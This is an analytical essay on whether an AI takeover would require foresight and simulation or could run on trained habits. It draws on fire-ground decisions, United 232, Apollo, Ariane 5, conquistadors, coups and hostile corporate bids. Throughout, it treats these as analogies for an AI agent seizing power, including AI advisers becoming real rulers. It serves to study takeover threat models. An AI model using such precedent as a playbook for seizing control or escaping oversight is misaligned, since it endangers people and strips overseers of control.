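To test habits, laboratory experiments change one fact about a small, simple environment. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes face changes that nobody prepared them for, with lives at stake and no second attempt. Experts in a sudden crisis have little time to simulate anything, so their cases show how well trained responses work without much simulation. Engineers planning a space mission have years and can simulate as much as they like.

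### Decisions on the fire ground

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how experts choose when they have no time to weigh options. They interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. They went through each incident step by step and found 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently.

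The fire officers mostly didn't compare options, though the researchers had expected them to compare only two at a time. The officers recognised the kind of fire and knew how to handle it. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and often didn't feel that they were deciding anything.

Three of the 32 incidents were stages of a single fire at an oil pumping station, where the results were quite different:

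| How officers handled the decision | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation, or a particular past case | 10 | 117 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 |
| Had to invent an option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

A tank ruptured in midwinter, and the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 15 metres high. The site had no water and very little foam. None of the local fire chiefs had seen anything like it, and they handled only 45% of their decisions by recognition, compared with 87% in the other incidents. They made almost no progress for two days, then stopped on the third to plan. Containing the fire took a week, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

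Novelty may not explain the whole difference, since the chiefs also had more time and made many of their decisions in groups. But the fire that was unprecedented for the chiefs was familiar to the consultants. A language model has read the work of far more specialists than any fire chief could call in, so it might be familiar with an event that would baffle one person, though none of those specialists has dealt with an AI takeover.

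The counts depend on what officers remembered and chose to say, and the researchers did not ask whether the decisions were right. In his chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Klein reports that later studies found lower rates of recognition. When researchers left out trivial decisions, the rate was 58% for expert fire officers and 46% for novices. For tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training, it was 42%. Experienced design engineers relied on recognition in 60% of difficult cases even without time pressure, so time pressure isn't the only reason experts rely on it.

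### One option at a time

Klein turned these findings into the recognition-primed decision model, which has three variants:

1. The expert recognises the situation and does the obvious thing.
2. The expert recognises the situation, imagines carrying out the obvious action to see whether anything would go wrong, and then does it.
3. The imagined action does go wrong, so the expert modifies it or drops it for the next most typical one, and imagines that in turn.

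(Klein later made the diagnosis of unclear situations a variant of its own, and the one in which the expert evaluates an action by imagining it became the third.)

One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a sign below a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, imagined his crew turning her over to fasten it, and saw that this would endanger all of them. The standard strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough. Then he remembered a belt that fastens from behind, which firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. He considered four options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

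He hadn't foreseen that a belt made to fit over a heavy coat would be too loose for a slender woman. She slipped through it and fell, but another crew had raised a ladder below and caught her. He had ruled out two bad plans by simulating them but missed the flaw in the third, and she survived because the ladder below provided some margin for error.

Both sides of the dispute about takeovers can use this model. Someone who thinks habits are enough can point out that recognition supplies the plan, usually a workable one, and that an expert short of time will carry it out without checking. A skeptic can reply that two of the three variants include counterfactual simulation. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008) describes pattern matching alone as too risky, because it sometimes suggests flawed options, and deliberation alone as too slow. The fireground study doesn't show how often officers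 could do without simulation, because the 127 situations it counts as recognised include those in which the officer went on to imagine the outcome.

A trained response can also protect people from something they haven't foreseen. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had less effect than it should have. The house was getting very hot and was oddly quiet. He didn't understand why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. He had never suspected that the main fire was in the basement. He called it a sixth sense, but the researchers think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they usually do.

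An agent could well learn a general habit of backing off when a situation doesn't match its expectations. This habit works for a fire crew because retreating means losing only a house, but for an agent partway through a takeover, retreating may mean that the plan has failed.

### When to trust recognition

Klein made his name by documenting how good experts' intuitions can be, and Kahneman by documenting how bad they can be. When the two of them wrote a paper together, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They accept the view that intuition is simply recognition, and they think it deserves trust under two conditions:

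- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues. A building usually gives some sign before it collapses. A share price gives hardly any sign of where it will go next, because if it did, traders would already have acted on it.
- The expert must have had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

People who lack skill often feel as sure as people who have it, so confidence doesn't show that an intuition can be trusted. An expert at one task may also not notice that the next task is a different kind. As an example of experts who had no chance to learn, Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

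A first takeover doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody has had feedback on one. Parts of it might meet the condition, since an agent that has repaired thousands of programs has had plenty of quick feedback about software.

The first condition is a problem for simulation as well as for habit. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political events almost impossible to predict, and cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which experts forecast them no better than ordinary newspaper readers. They attribute this more to the complexity of the events than to the experts' failings. If a plan depended on such a forecast, thinking further ahead might not help. But they consider warfare regular enough to reward skill despite its uncertainty, so some aspects of conflict between groups can be predicted.

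### United Airlines 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart at 37,000 feet and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move any of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) explains that the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all thought losing all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure. In the closest drill, pilots lost only two.

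United Flight 232 began to turn and descend to the right. The captain, Al Haynes, reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings came level. The New Neo's *Remembering United Flight 232* quotes him as saying that he had no idea how the crew had thought of doing this, and that they hadn't known what to expect. If he remembered correctly, the crew tried the most important action of the flight without predicting its result.

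A training pilot travelling as a passenger then took over the throttles, one in each hand. He knew from landings without flaps that engine power would have to control the descent. The crew had also practised many of their other tasks, including shutting down an engine and sharing out work in the cockpit. According to NATCA (2016), the US air traffic controllers' union, a live disaster drill had helped prepare the people on the ground.

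Steering with the throttles still took some prediction. The aircraft pitched slowly up and down about once a minute and could take 20 to 40 seconds to respond to a change in thrust, so the training pilot had to act on where it was going to be. He had about half an hour to try things and see what they did, but he could not correct a mistake made in the last 20 seconds. About 100 feet above the runway at Sioux City, the right wing dropped. The aircraft broke up, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

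Simulating the problem beforehand might not have helped. The NTSB later asked experienced DC-10 pilots to fly the same profile in a simulator. They could control the speed, the direction or the rate of descent, but hardly ever all three at once, and the NTSB concluded that the manoeuvre could not be taught. Foresight might have helped more at the design stage. AVweb mentions that NASA pilots later landed a similar airliner, an MD-11, on engine thrust alone. A computer that engineers had programmed to adjust the thrust helped them.

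Haynes gave much of the credit to luck, writing that the things the crew tried "happened to be the right things" (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation). Four years earlier, a Japan Air Lines crew also tried to steer with the engines after their Boeing 747 lost all hydraulics. They stayed in the air for about half an hour before they hit a mountain, and 520 people died. That aircraft had also lost most of its tail fin, so the comparison isn't exact, but studying only the Sioux City crew would give too favourable an idea of what improvisation can do.

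### Apollo 13

On 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, more than 300,000 kilometres from Earth. The command module was losing oxygen and power, so the three astronauts moved into the lunar module, designed to keep two men alive for about two days. It had to keep all three alive for most of the journey home, which took more than three days.

The Apollo 13 crew and flight controllers had prepared for much of what they did, though people often tell it as a story of improvisation. In an exercise before Apollo 10, instructors had cut the command module's power near the Moon, and the controllers had failed to get the lunar module running in time to save the simulated crew. Some of them kept working on the problem and drafted procedures for using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 9's crew had also fired the lunar module's engine with the two craft joined together, which Apollo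 13's crew had to do to get home.

Other steps were new. The lunar module was running out of canisters to absorb carbon dioxide, and the command module's spares were square, while the lunar module used round ones. Engineers in Houston built an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard, hoses and tape that they knew were on board, and tested it before reading the instructions to the crew. Controllers also had to work out how to restart a cold command module on very little battery power. They wrote a new checklist, and other astronauts ran through it in a simulator while the spacecraft was still on its way back.

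The crew of United 232 had 44 minutes and no simulator, so they tried things on the aircraft itself, while the Apollo controllers had days and a building full of equipment and could try things on the ground first. The engineer Jens Rasmussen describes both methods in *Decision Making in Action*. He writes that when neither a skill nor a stored rule fits the situation, people work from a mental model of the system and test their plans by thought experiment or by physical trial and error. The choice seems to depend largely on what they have time for and how much harm a failed trial would do.

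### Projects that worked the first time

People sometimes have years to prepare for a task but only one attempt at it. Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon in July 1969. In August 2012, a hovering, rocket-powered platform lowered NASA's Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables, a method no earlier mission had used. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded over two weeks starting in December 2021, on its way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no repair crew could reach it.

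| | Apollo 11 | Curiosity | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested parts | Apollo 8 orbited the Moon; Apollo 9 flew the lunar module around Earth | Parachute in a wind tunnel, radar on aircraft | Full-size sunshield and mirror in a clean room |
| Rehearsals | Apollo 10 descended to about 15 km above the Moon; crews practised landings in simulators | Controllers practised, but nobody could rehearse the whole landing | Engineers repeated the unfolding on the ground; controllers practised with faults |
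| Explicit simulation | Computed trajectories and simulated emergencies | Thousands of computed landings with varied winds and air densities | Computer models of structure and temperature |
| Margin for error | The crew could abort almost until touchdown | A landing zone about 20 km long and 7 km wide | Controllers could pause between most steps |
| What remained untried | The final descent, and take-off from the Moon | The complete sequence, in Martian air and gravity | Unfolding in weightlessness and vacuum |

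All three teams simulated a great deal, but they also left as little untried as they could. Apollo 10 is the clearest case. NASA used an entire mission to the Moon as a rehearsal, which left little for Apollo 11 to do for the first time except descend the last 15 kilometres and come back up. An AI agent's small trials follow much the same method, although NASA had no opponents trying to stop it.

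The simulations also produced habits. In an exercise shortly before Apollo 11, the instructors set off an obscure computer alarm, and the controllers called off the simulated landing though they could safely have continued. They then drew up a list of alarms and the right response to each. When alarms of this kind went off during the real descent, an engineer found them on the list and the controllers told the crew to go on. Their response was what LeCun calls "compiled", in that they didn't have to work out what an overloaded computer would do next because someone had already done so.

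When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars, a radio signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, twice as long as the landing itself, so no human could intervene. The rover's software followed rules for responding to what its sensors measured. Engineers had done nearly all of the prediction years before, by testing those rules in thousands of simulated landings.

Reliability was the harder problem for Webb. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, which are parts whose failure could end or cripple the mission. If each had worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of all 344 working would have been about 3% (0.99³⁴⁴). For a 90% chance, each had to fail less than once in about 3,000 tries. Computed forecasts alone can't establish a figure like that, so the engineers also had to test the actual hardware, which revealed faults that nobody had predicted, such as tears in the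 sunshield and fasteners that shook loose.

### A habit outside its range

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 and destroyed itself about 40 seconds later. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years, to track the rocket's position and movement. One routine converted a number related to sideways speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit early in its flight, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster. The number overflowed, and the unit running the software shut down. Its backup, running the same software, had already failed in the same way. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

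The routine was a habit in a fairly literal sense, because it gave the response that had always worked without checking whether the situation still resembled the old one. The new situation was another rocket launch, similar to earlier ones by most measures, but with one quantity outside its former range.

An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that nobody had tested the unit against Ariane 5's own trajectory. The engineers had simulated the flight, but with software in place of the real unit. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory.

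The skeptic can fairly say that a missing simulation caused the Ariane 5 disaster, but the engineers could have prevented it without one. They could have switched off the routine after lift-off, when it no longer did anything useful. They had also found seven conversions that might overflow but protected only four, to save computing time. A rule to protect all seven would have saved the rocket, even if nobody knew how fast Ariane 5 would fly.

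### How often planners get it right

Apollo 11, Curiosity and Webb are famous because they worked. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected results from more than 16,000 of them, including dams, railways, computer systems and Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 47.9% met their budget targets, 8.5% met both budget and schedule targets, and only 0.5% met their targets for budget, schedule and benefits.

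Nearly all of these projects had plans and forecasts, and in nearly all of them the forecasts were wrong in some important respect, so they are poor evidence that foresight is reliable. But the 99.5% includes many dams and railways that people finished, late and at greater cost, because they could correct the plan as they went along. Webb cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade late, and it works very well. A plan that can't tolerate delay, or that fails if an opponent notices it early, leaves much less room for correction.

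Average cost overruns also vary by type of project, from 1% for solar power to 157% for the Olympic Games and 238% for nuclear waste storage. Flyvbjerg attributes much of this to repetition. Solar farm builders install the same panel thousands of times and get better as they go, while each Olympic host city starts almost from nothing. People building large projects seem to benefit from familiar parts, as small language models did on linked puzzles.

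Flyvbjerg's main advice on forecasting is to rely less on imagining how one's own project will unfold, which tends to make planners too optimistic, and to start from the average outcome of similar projects. This often gives a better forecast than simulation, but it needs a set of similar cases, and there are none for an AI takeover. Kahneman and Klein suggest a remedy that needs no past cases, the "premortem", in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. A language model can do this as easily as a project team, although the value of the list depends on how well its author understands the people and machines involved.

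### Whether the simulation was necessary

Every clear success described here on a new task that allowed only one attempt involved simulation. United 232 comes closest to being an exception. Its crew first used the throttles without forecasting the effect, never rehearsed the landing, and saved 184 people. But they had to predict the plane's motion a short time ahead to steer at all, they had half an hour of feedback, and they still lost the aircraft. The fire officers succeeded more often, mainly because most of their fires differed from earlier ones only in the details.

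We can't conclude that the planners succeeded because they simulated, or that they needed to simulate to succeed. Space agencies simulate everything they can, since simulating a landing costs far less than losing a spacecraft, and the missions that fail have used simulation too. To find out whether simulation was necessary, we would need comparable missions flown without it, and no agency would fly one. Ariane 5 is the closest case we have. It suggests that simulation catches faults people would otherwise miss, but that a cautious rule can sometimes catch them too.

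The engineers had another advantage that someone planning a takeover would lack. They could simulate a Mars landing in detail because gravity and air resistance follow known equations, and where the equations were not enough, they could usually test a part or allow a safety margin. No such equations exist for how people react to an attempt to seize control, though some conquerors and coup plotters succeeded without them.

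## Conquests, coups and corporate takeovers taken apart into steps

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, having heard rumours of a rich empire inland. Two years later he held its capital. If he could do that while knowing so little, seizing power may take less foresight than the skeptic supposes. But Cortés may also have only been using practised methods in a new place.

### Three conquests

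Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2020, compared Cortés with two contemporaries. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannon than he did. All three started with a tiny share of their opponents' resources, had only moderately better technology, and learned most of what they needed on the way. They also often fought their own side. Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI takeover is less implausible than people sometimes think, because it wouldn't need godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined.

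Kokotajlo doesn't think technology is enough to explain the conquests. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered it. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. The Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

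Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. But if his explanation is right, the cases show that practised people can succeed against an unfamiliar opponent, which supports the view that habits are enough. Kokotajlo acknowledges that an AI system wouldn't have had this practice, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it. If it did, it would presumably be by working out what would happen, which the skeptic says present systems can't do.

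### The routine of conquest

The historian Matthew Restall makes a stronger case for precedent in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). He writes that Cortés and Pizarro "were not original in their decisions and actions" (quoted in SuperSummary). By 1519, Spaniards in the Caribbean had a fairly standard procedure. They claimed legal authority, often by reading out a document that demanded submission. They looked for gold, interpreters and local allies, and used conspicuous violence to frighten everyone else.

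Capturing the ruler was part of the procedure too. Ife, in *Old World Princes And New World Potentates*, says the early conquistadors sought out the highest authority wherever they went. Spaniards had captured the chief Caonabo on Hispaniola in the 1490s, and Cortés later lived there for several years. When Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, he repeated what Cortés had done to the Aztec emperor Moctezuma 13 years earlier. Pizarro couldn't read, but he hardly needed to read about the conquest of Mexico, which was famous among Spaniards in the Americas.

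*Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a review in Times Higher Education, argues that Restall sometimes attacks straw men and that earlier historians had already debunked many of the myths he addresses. This criticism of the book's originality doesn't count against the claim that the conquerors followed a routine.

The routine wasn't enough for Cortés to complete the conquest, though. He ruled through Moctezuma for some months, until the people of Tenochtitlán, the capital, rebelled and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. To take the city back, he needed control of the lake around it. He had 13 boats built inland and carried in pieces to the shore, which meant deciding months ahead what the siege would require. He was familiar with both boats and sieges, but nobody had trained him to combine them in this way.

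### Allies and disease

By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army. Restall concludes that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. A large coalition defeated its old enemy, and the Spaniards, its smallest member, ended up in charge, so it is misleading to say that five hundred men conquered an empire.

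The allies also made up for much of Cortés's ignorance. He didn't have to work out which cities resented Aztec rule, because their leaders told him. He was again borrowing foresight, this time from people instead of books. The allies were less able to foresee how he would treat them, and the Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed.

Critics of Kokotajlo's argument most often object that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests, and that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico with a second Spanish expedition, that it struck Cortés's allies as well, and that the defenders still fielded a huge army at the end. The objection is stronger for Peru, where an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo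 thinks disease helped the invaders mainly by causing chaos they could exploit, and points out that it played no part in Afonso's victories.

Afonso's case limits how much disease can explain, but he was trying to hold ports, not to rule India. For the two larger conquests, we can't tell how the same men would have done against healthy opponents. Nobody planned the epidemics, so whatever part of the conquerors' success came from disease was due to neither habit nor foresight.

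### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases for their success. After studying Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a third case like theirs, looked for one, and found Afonso. This is some evidence of a pattern, but he was looking for a conqueror who won. He also writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, but the historical record gives this claim less support.

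In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to Mexico to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés defeated him and took over his men. In 1528, Narváez landed in Florida to look for a rich empire of his own. He marched inland with about 300 men, lost contact with his ships, and found no empire. Four survivors reached Spanish Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, tried to conquer the same region in 1539 with about 600 men. He captured one chief after another and died there in 1542. Only about half of his men got out.

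Both men knew the routine as well as anyone. It failed them because capturing any one ruler in that region gave control of little more than a few towns. Even Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea route as they had planned. He also had to conquer Goa twice in 1510, after losing it within months. He could learn from that setback, a chance Narváez didn't get.

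### Why soldiers join a coup

Coups give us many more cases to compare. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours, according to the publisher's summary of his book *Seizing Power*. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, and rejects comparisons to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Soldiers don't want to fight one another and especially don't want to be on the losing side, so they back whoever they expect to win.

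A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Ending up on the losing side would cost him C, and standing by the government is worth L to him as a matter of principle, whoever wins. If he joins, he expects −C(1 − p). If he stays loyal, he expects L − Cp. He does better by joining when

p > ½ + L/(2C)

If C is 10 and L is 1, an officer joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 55% chance, although he would rather not. If L is 5, he needs 75%, and if L is 10, he never joins. So when loyalty is weak, a small change in what officers believe about one another can lead most of them to switch sides at once.

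The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's most striking case. Senior officers supported it, and the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the plotters had little support and that troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament, as Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. The plotters had a partial precedent from 1964, when party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev after he went on holiday and the country accepted it. Mikhail Gorbachev was also on holiday in 1991, but by then Russia had an elected president who could call on people to resist.

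Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo and seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Officers who believed he was divine could hardly weigh his order against their chances of winning, so L in the calculation above is very large. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that in one of those cases, loyal mid-level officers simply arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

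If Singh is even roughly right, the hard part of a coup is predicting what other officers will believe, including what they will believe about each other. In a country that has had several coups, plotters can base much of this prediction on experience, but elsewhere they need another basis for it.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt if the military or other insiders openly and illegally try to remove the head of government. An attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 plotters held Gorbachev for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Of 457 attempts, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes*, a later count from the same data, lists 245 successes in 491 attempts (49.9%).

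Powell and Thyne's figures make seizing a state look easier than it is, because they leave out plots that never became open attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%, and some conspiracies surely never came to light.

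Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. On this account, plotters forecast before they act, and the many who see no good chance never try. The 50% success rate would then be no evidence of how well an agent would do if it acted from habit at a moment it hadn't chosen.

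Coup plotters seem to copy earlier coups. *Coup Contagion?*, by Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell in allAfrica, describes how Egypt's Free Officers, a group of nationalist soldiers, overthrew the king in 1952. Imitators succeeded in Iraq in 1958 and in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969, while governments in Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered similar plots in time. Singh thinks recent plotters in Africa learn more from their own countries' past coups than from their neighbours'.

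Anyone could read about the pattern after 1968, when the strategist Edward Luttwak published a handbook on it. Time, in *How to Seize a Country*, described this knowledge as now "systematized". Luttwak thought the method unsuited to some states, including federal ones and healthy democracies, and called coups "quite unpredictable" (quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, 2016). Governments also read the book, and the publisher of the revised edition, *Coup d'État* (2016), credits it with inspiring precautions around the world.

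A method that worked recently can still fail in the same place. Niger's junta took power in a coup in 2023. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that on 29 August 2026 other soldiers fought the junta's forces in the capital for several hours in an apparent coup attempt, and that the government said it had regained control.

### Hostile bids and borrowed money

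Business takeovers happen within the law, and they show especially clearly how people combine familiar methods into a new plan. In a hostile bid, a buyer offers to purchase a company's shares directly from its shareholders, against the wishes of its directors. In 1953, the British financier Charles Clore used a hostile bid to buy J. Sears, a chain of shoe shops. He had noticed that its shops were worth far more than the value recorded in its accounts. After the purchase, he sold many of the shops to raise cash and rented them back.

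Every part of this already existed. Shareholders had long been free to sell to anyone, companies had sold and rented back property before, and a 1948 law had made British companies publish fuller accounts. Clore's contribution was mainly to realize that these parts could be combined, and that shareholders would take the money whatever the directors told them.

In a leveraged buyout, the buyer borrows most of the price and repays it from the company's own assets and earnings, much as a landlord pays a mortgage out of the rent. In 1955, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean bought the Waterman shipping company largely with bank loans, then repaid part of them with cash that Waterman already held.

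Borrowing makes a takeover depend more on a forecast. Someone who buys a company for $100 million with their own money loses 10% if it turns out to be worth $90 million. If they borrowed $90 million of the price, they lose everything they put in. In 1988, the Canadian developer Robert Campeau used mostly borrowed money to buy Federated Department Stores for about $6.6 billion. The stores couldn't earn enough to pay the interest, and Federated filed for bankruptcy in January 1990.

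Ronald Perelman combined both methods in 1985. His company Pantry Pride, a former supermarket chain, made a hostile bid for Revlon, a much larger cosmetics company, and financed it with high-yield "junk" bonds. Revlon's directors tried to sell to a friendlier buyer, but a Delaware court stopped them. Perelman, who had first offered $47.50 a share, won with a bid of $58.

A plan made of familiar steps can still fail. In 1968, Saul Steinberg's computer-leasing company, Leasco, took over Reliance, an insurer many times its size. The next year he prepared a similar bid for Chemical Bank in New York. Bankers and politicians united to oppose him, Leasco's share price fell, and within weeks he gave up without making a formal offer. The steps were much the same as in the Reliance takeover, but people cared more about who owned a large bank than about who owned an insurer.

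### The steps side by side

The table covers one successful conquest, coup and corporate takeover each. Iraq's 1958 coup is the example of a coup because its leaders had both a foreign model and earlier Iraqi coups to draw on.

| Case | Step | Earlier example | What was new | Was foresight needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Capture the ruler | Chiefs in the Caribbean | He ruled millions | Little to do it; Cortés failed to foresee the revolt |
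| | Recruit local enemies of the ruler | Canaries and Caribbean | Tens of thousands of allies | Some, though allies supplied much of it |
| | Besiege the capital | European sieges | Boats carried overland to a lake | Yes, months ahead |
| Iraq, 1958 | Form a secret group of officers | Egypt, before 1952 | Little | Little |
| | Take the capital | Iraqi coup of 1936 | Circumstances on the day | Some, to recognise the chance |
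| | Get other officers to accept it | Egypt, 1952 | A different army and monarchy | Yes, about what they would believe |
| | Avoid foreign intervention | Britain restored a friendly government in Iraq in 1941 | Britain and the US sent troops only to neighbouring countries | Yes, or luck |
| Perelman and Revlon, 1985 | Bid directly to shareholders | Clore, 1953 | Little | Some, about the price they would accept |
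| | Borrow against the target | McLean, 1955 | Junk bonds in a hostile bid, itself a recent idea | Yes, about what Revlon could repay |
| | Defeat the directors' preferred buyer | Earlier bidding contests | A new court ruling on directors' duties | Partly; Perelman could also raise his offer and sue |

Nearly every step had a close precedent, which supports the reply that new plans can be built from known steps. But a table of the failures would look similar. Narváez and de Soto followed the same routine as Cortés, the Soviet plotters had the removal of Khrushchev in 1964 as a precedent, and Steinberg had completed a successful takeover the year before. So having a precedent for each step doesn't distinguish the plans that worked from those that failed. The difference was often whether people responded as they had the last time, and the rows where foresight mattered most are mainly about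 those responses.

We drew up the steps in the table after the event, and they are so broad that it is easy to find an earlier example of each. Any such table would share this weakness. A fairer test would have historians divide many successful and failed attempts into steps without knowing the outcomes, then rate how familiar each step was and whether anyone had predicted its result. Nobody seems to have done this.

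### From conquerors to AI systems

These cases count against one short version of the skeptic's argument, which holds that a seizure of power that looks unprecedented must have required people to simulate something wholly new. The winning side may have been following a routine that was new only to the losers. Cortés looked unprecedented to the Aztecs, but to people in a Caribbean port he looked like one more expedition leader.

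These cases can't show that an agent without foresight could have done the same. Cortés, Perelman and the Iraqi officers may have imagined consequences without recording it, as people do all the time. As with the space missions, there is no comparison group that acted from habit alone.

The winners also mostly took over positions whose holders people were already used to obeying. Iraqi soldiers were used to following generals, and Revlon's staff were used to having owners. No army or civil service is used to taking orders from an AI system that has removed its human superiors. Kokotajlo suggests a way round this, in which one group of people defeats another with the help of AI advisers, who have become the real rulers by the end. Much of that conflict would be between people and would have plenty of precedents, but the point at which the advisers stop taking instructions would lack them.

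Finally, historians count successes generously. A coup counts as a success if it lasts a week, and a corporate takeover counts even if the raider loses the company to its creditors two years later. The conquest of Peru counts too, although the Spanish didn't finish putting down Inca resistance until 1572 and lost Peru in the 1820s. An AI takeover would have to be permanent, which none of these successes had to be.

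## Opponents who adapt to the plan

Narváez, the Soviet plotters and Steinberg all used methods that had worked before, and failed because people responded differently. A skeptic can build a stronger argument from these failures. Even if every step of a takeover is familiar and the agent has practised moving from each step to the next, its opponents will still try to stop it and will adapt their response to its plan. They will create situations that aren't in any record, because nobody had a reason to create them until the agent acted.

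A Martian crater is new to a rover, but it doesn't change in response to the rover's route. We can call this fixed novelty. Strategic novelty arises when the setting changes because of what the agent does. More data usually overcomes fixed novelty, since any crater becomes familiar after enough drives. It helps less with strategic novelty, because every success gives opponents a reason to change what they do.

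### When an accurate record misleads

A footballer taking a penalty and the goalkeeper facing it choose a side at almost the same moment. Suppose the chance of a goal depends on their choices like this, with left and right as the kicker sees them:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 30% | 90% |
| Kick right | 90% | 50% |

The keeper dived left for 80 of the last 100 penalties. On that record, a kick to the right scores 82% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%) and a kick to the left only 42%, so the kicker always goes right. The keeper notices and starts diving right, and the kicker's success rate falls to 50%.

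The record was accurate, but the keeper used to dive left because earlier kickers mostly kicked left, and this kicker changed that pattern by acting on the figures. A record of 10,000 penalties would have misled the kicker just as badly. Poker players face the same danger, and *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) presents methods for finding strategies that exploit an opponent's habits without becoming too easy to exploit in turn.

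### The poison pill

Corporate raiders met strategic novelty in the 1980s. A raider would offer cash for just over half of a company's shares and announce that the remaining shareholders would later get something worth less. Shareholders rushed to sell, even if they thought the price was too low. Martin Lipton, a lawyer who defended companies against such bids, writes that he invented a remedy in 1982 (Lipton, in *Pills, Polls, and Professors Redux*). It became known as the poison pill, and the two sides then took turns adapting to each other:

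| When | Who moved | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1984 | Defenders | Under a new kind of pill, a raider who buys a large stake and then merges with the company must sell its own shares cheaply to the other shareholders |
| May 1985 | The raider James Goldsmith | He buys a large stake in Crown Zellerbach, a paper company, and doesn't merge |
| November 1985 | Delaware's Supreme Court | It rules that the pill is legal |
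| December 1985 | Defenders | A new version penalises a raider just for buying too large a stake |
| 1990s | Bidders | They combine their offers with a shareholder vote to replace the directors, who can cancel the pill |
| 1990s | Defenders | Many newly listed companies make their directors harder to replace, often by electing only some of them each year |

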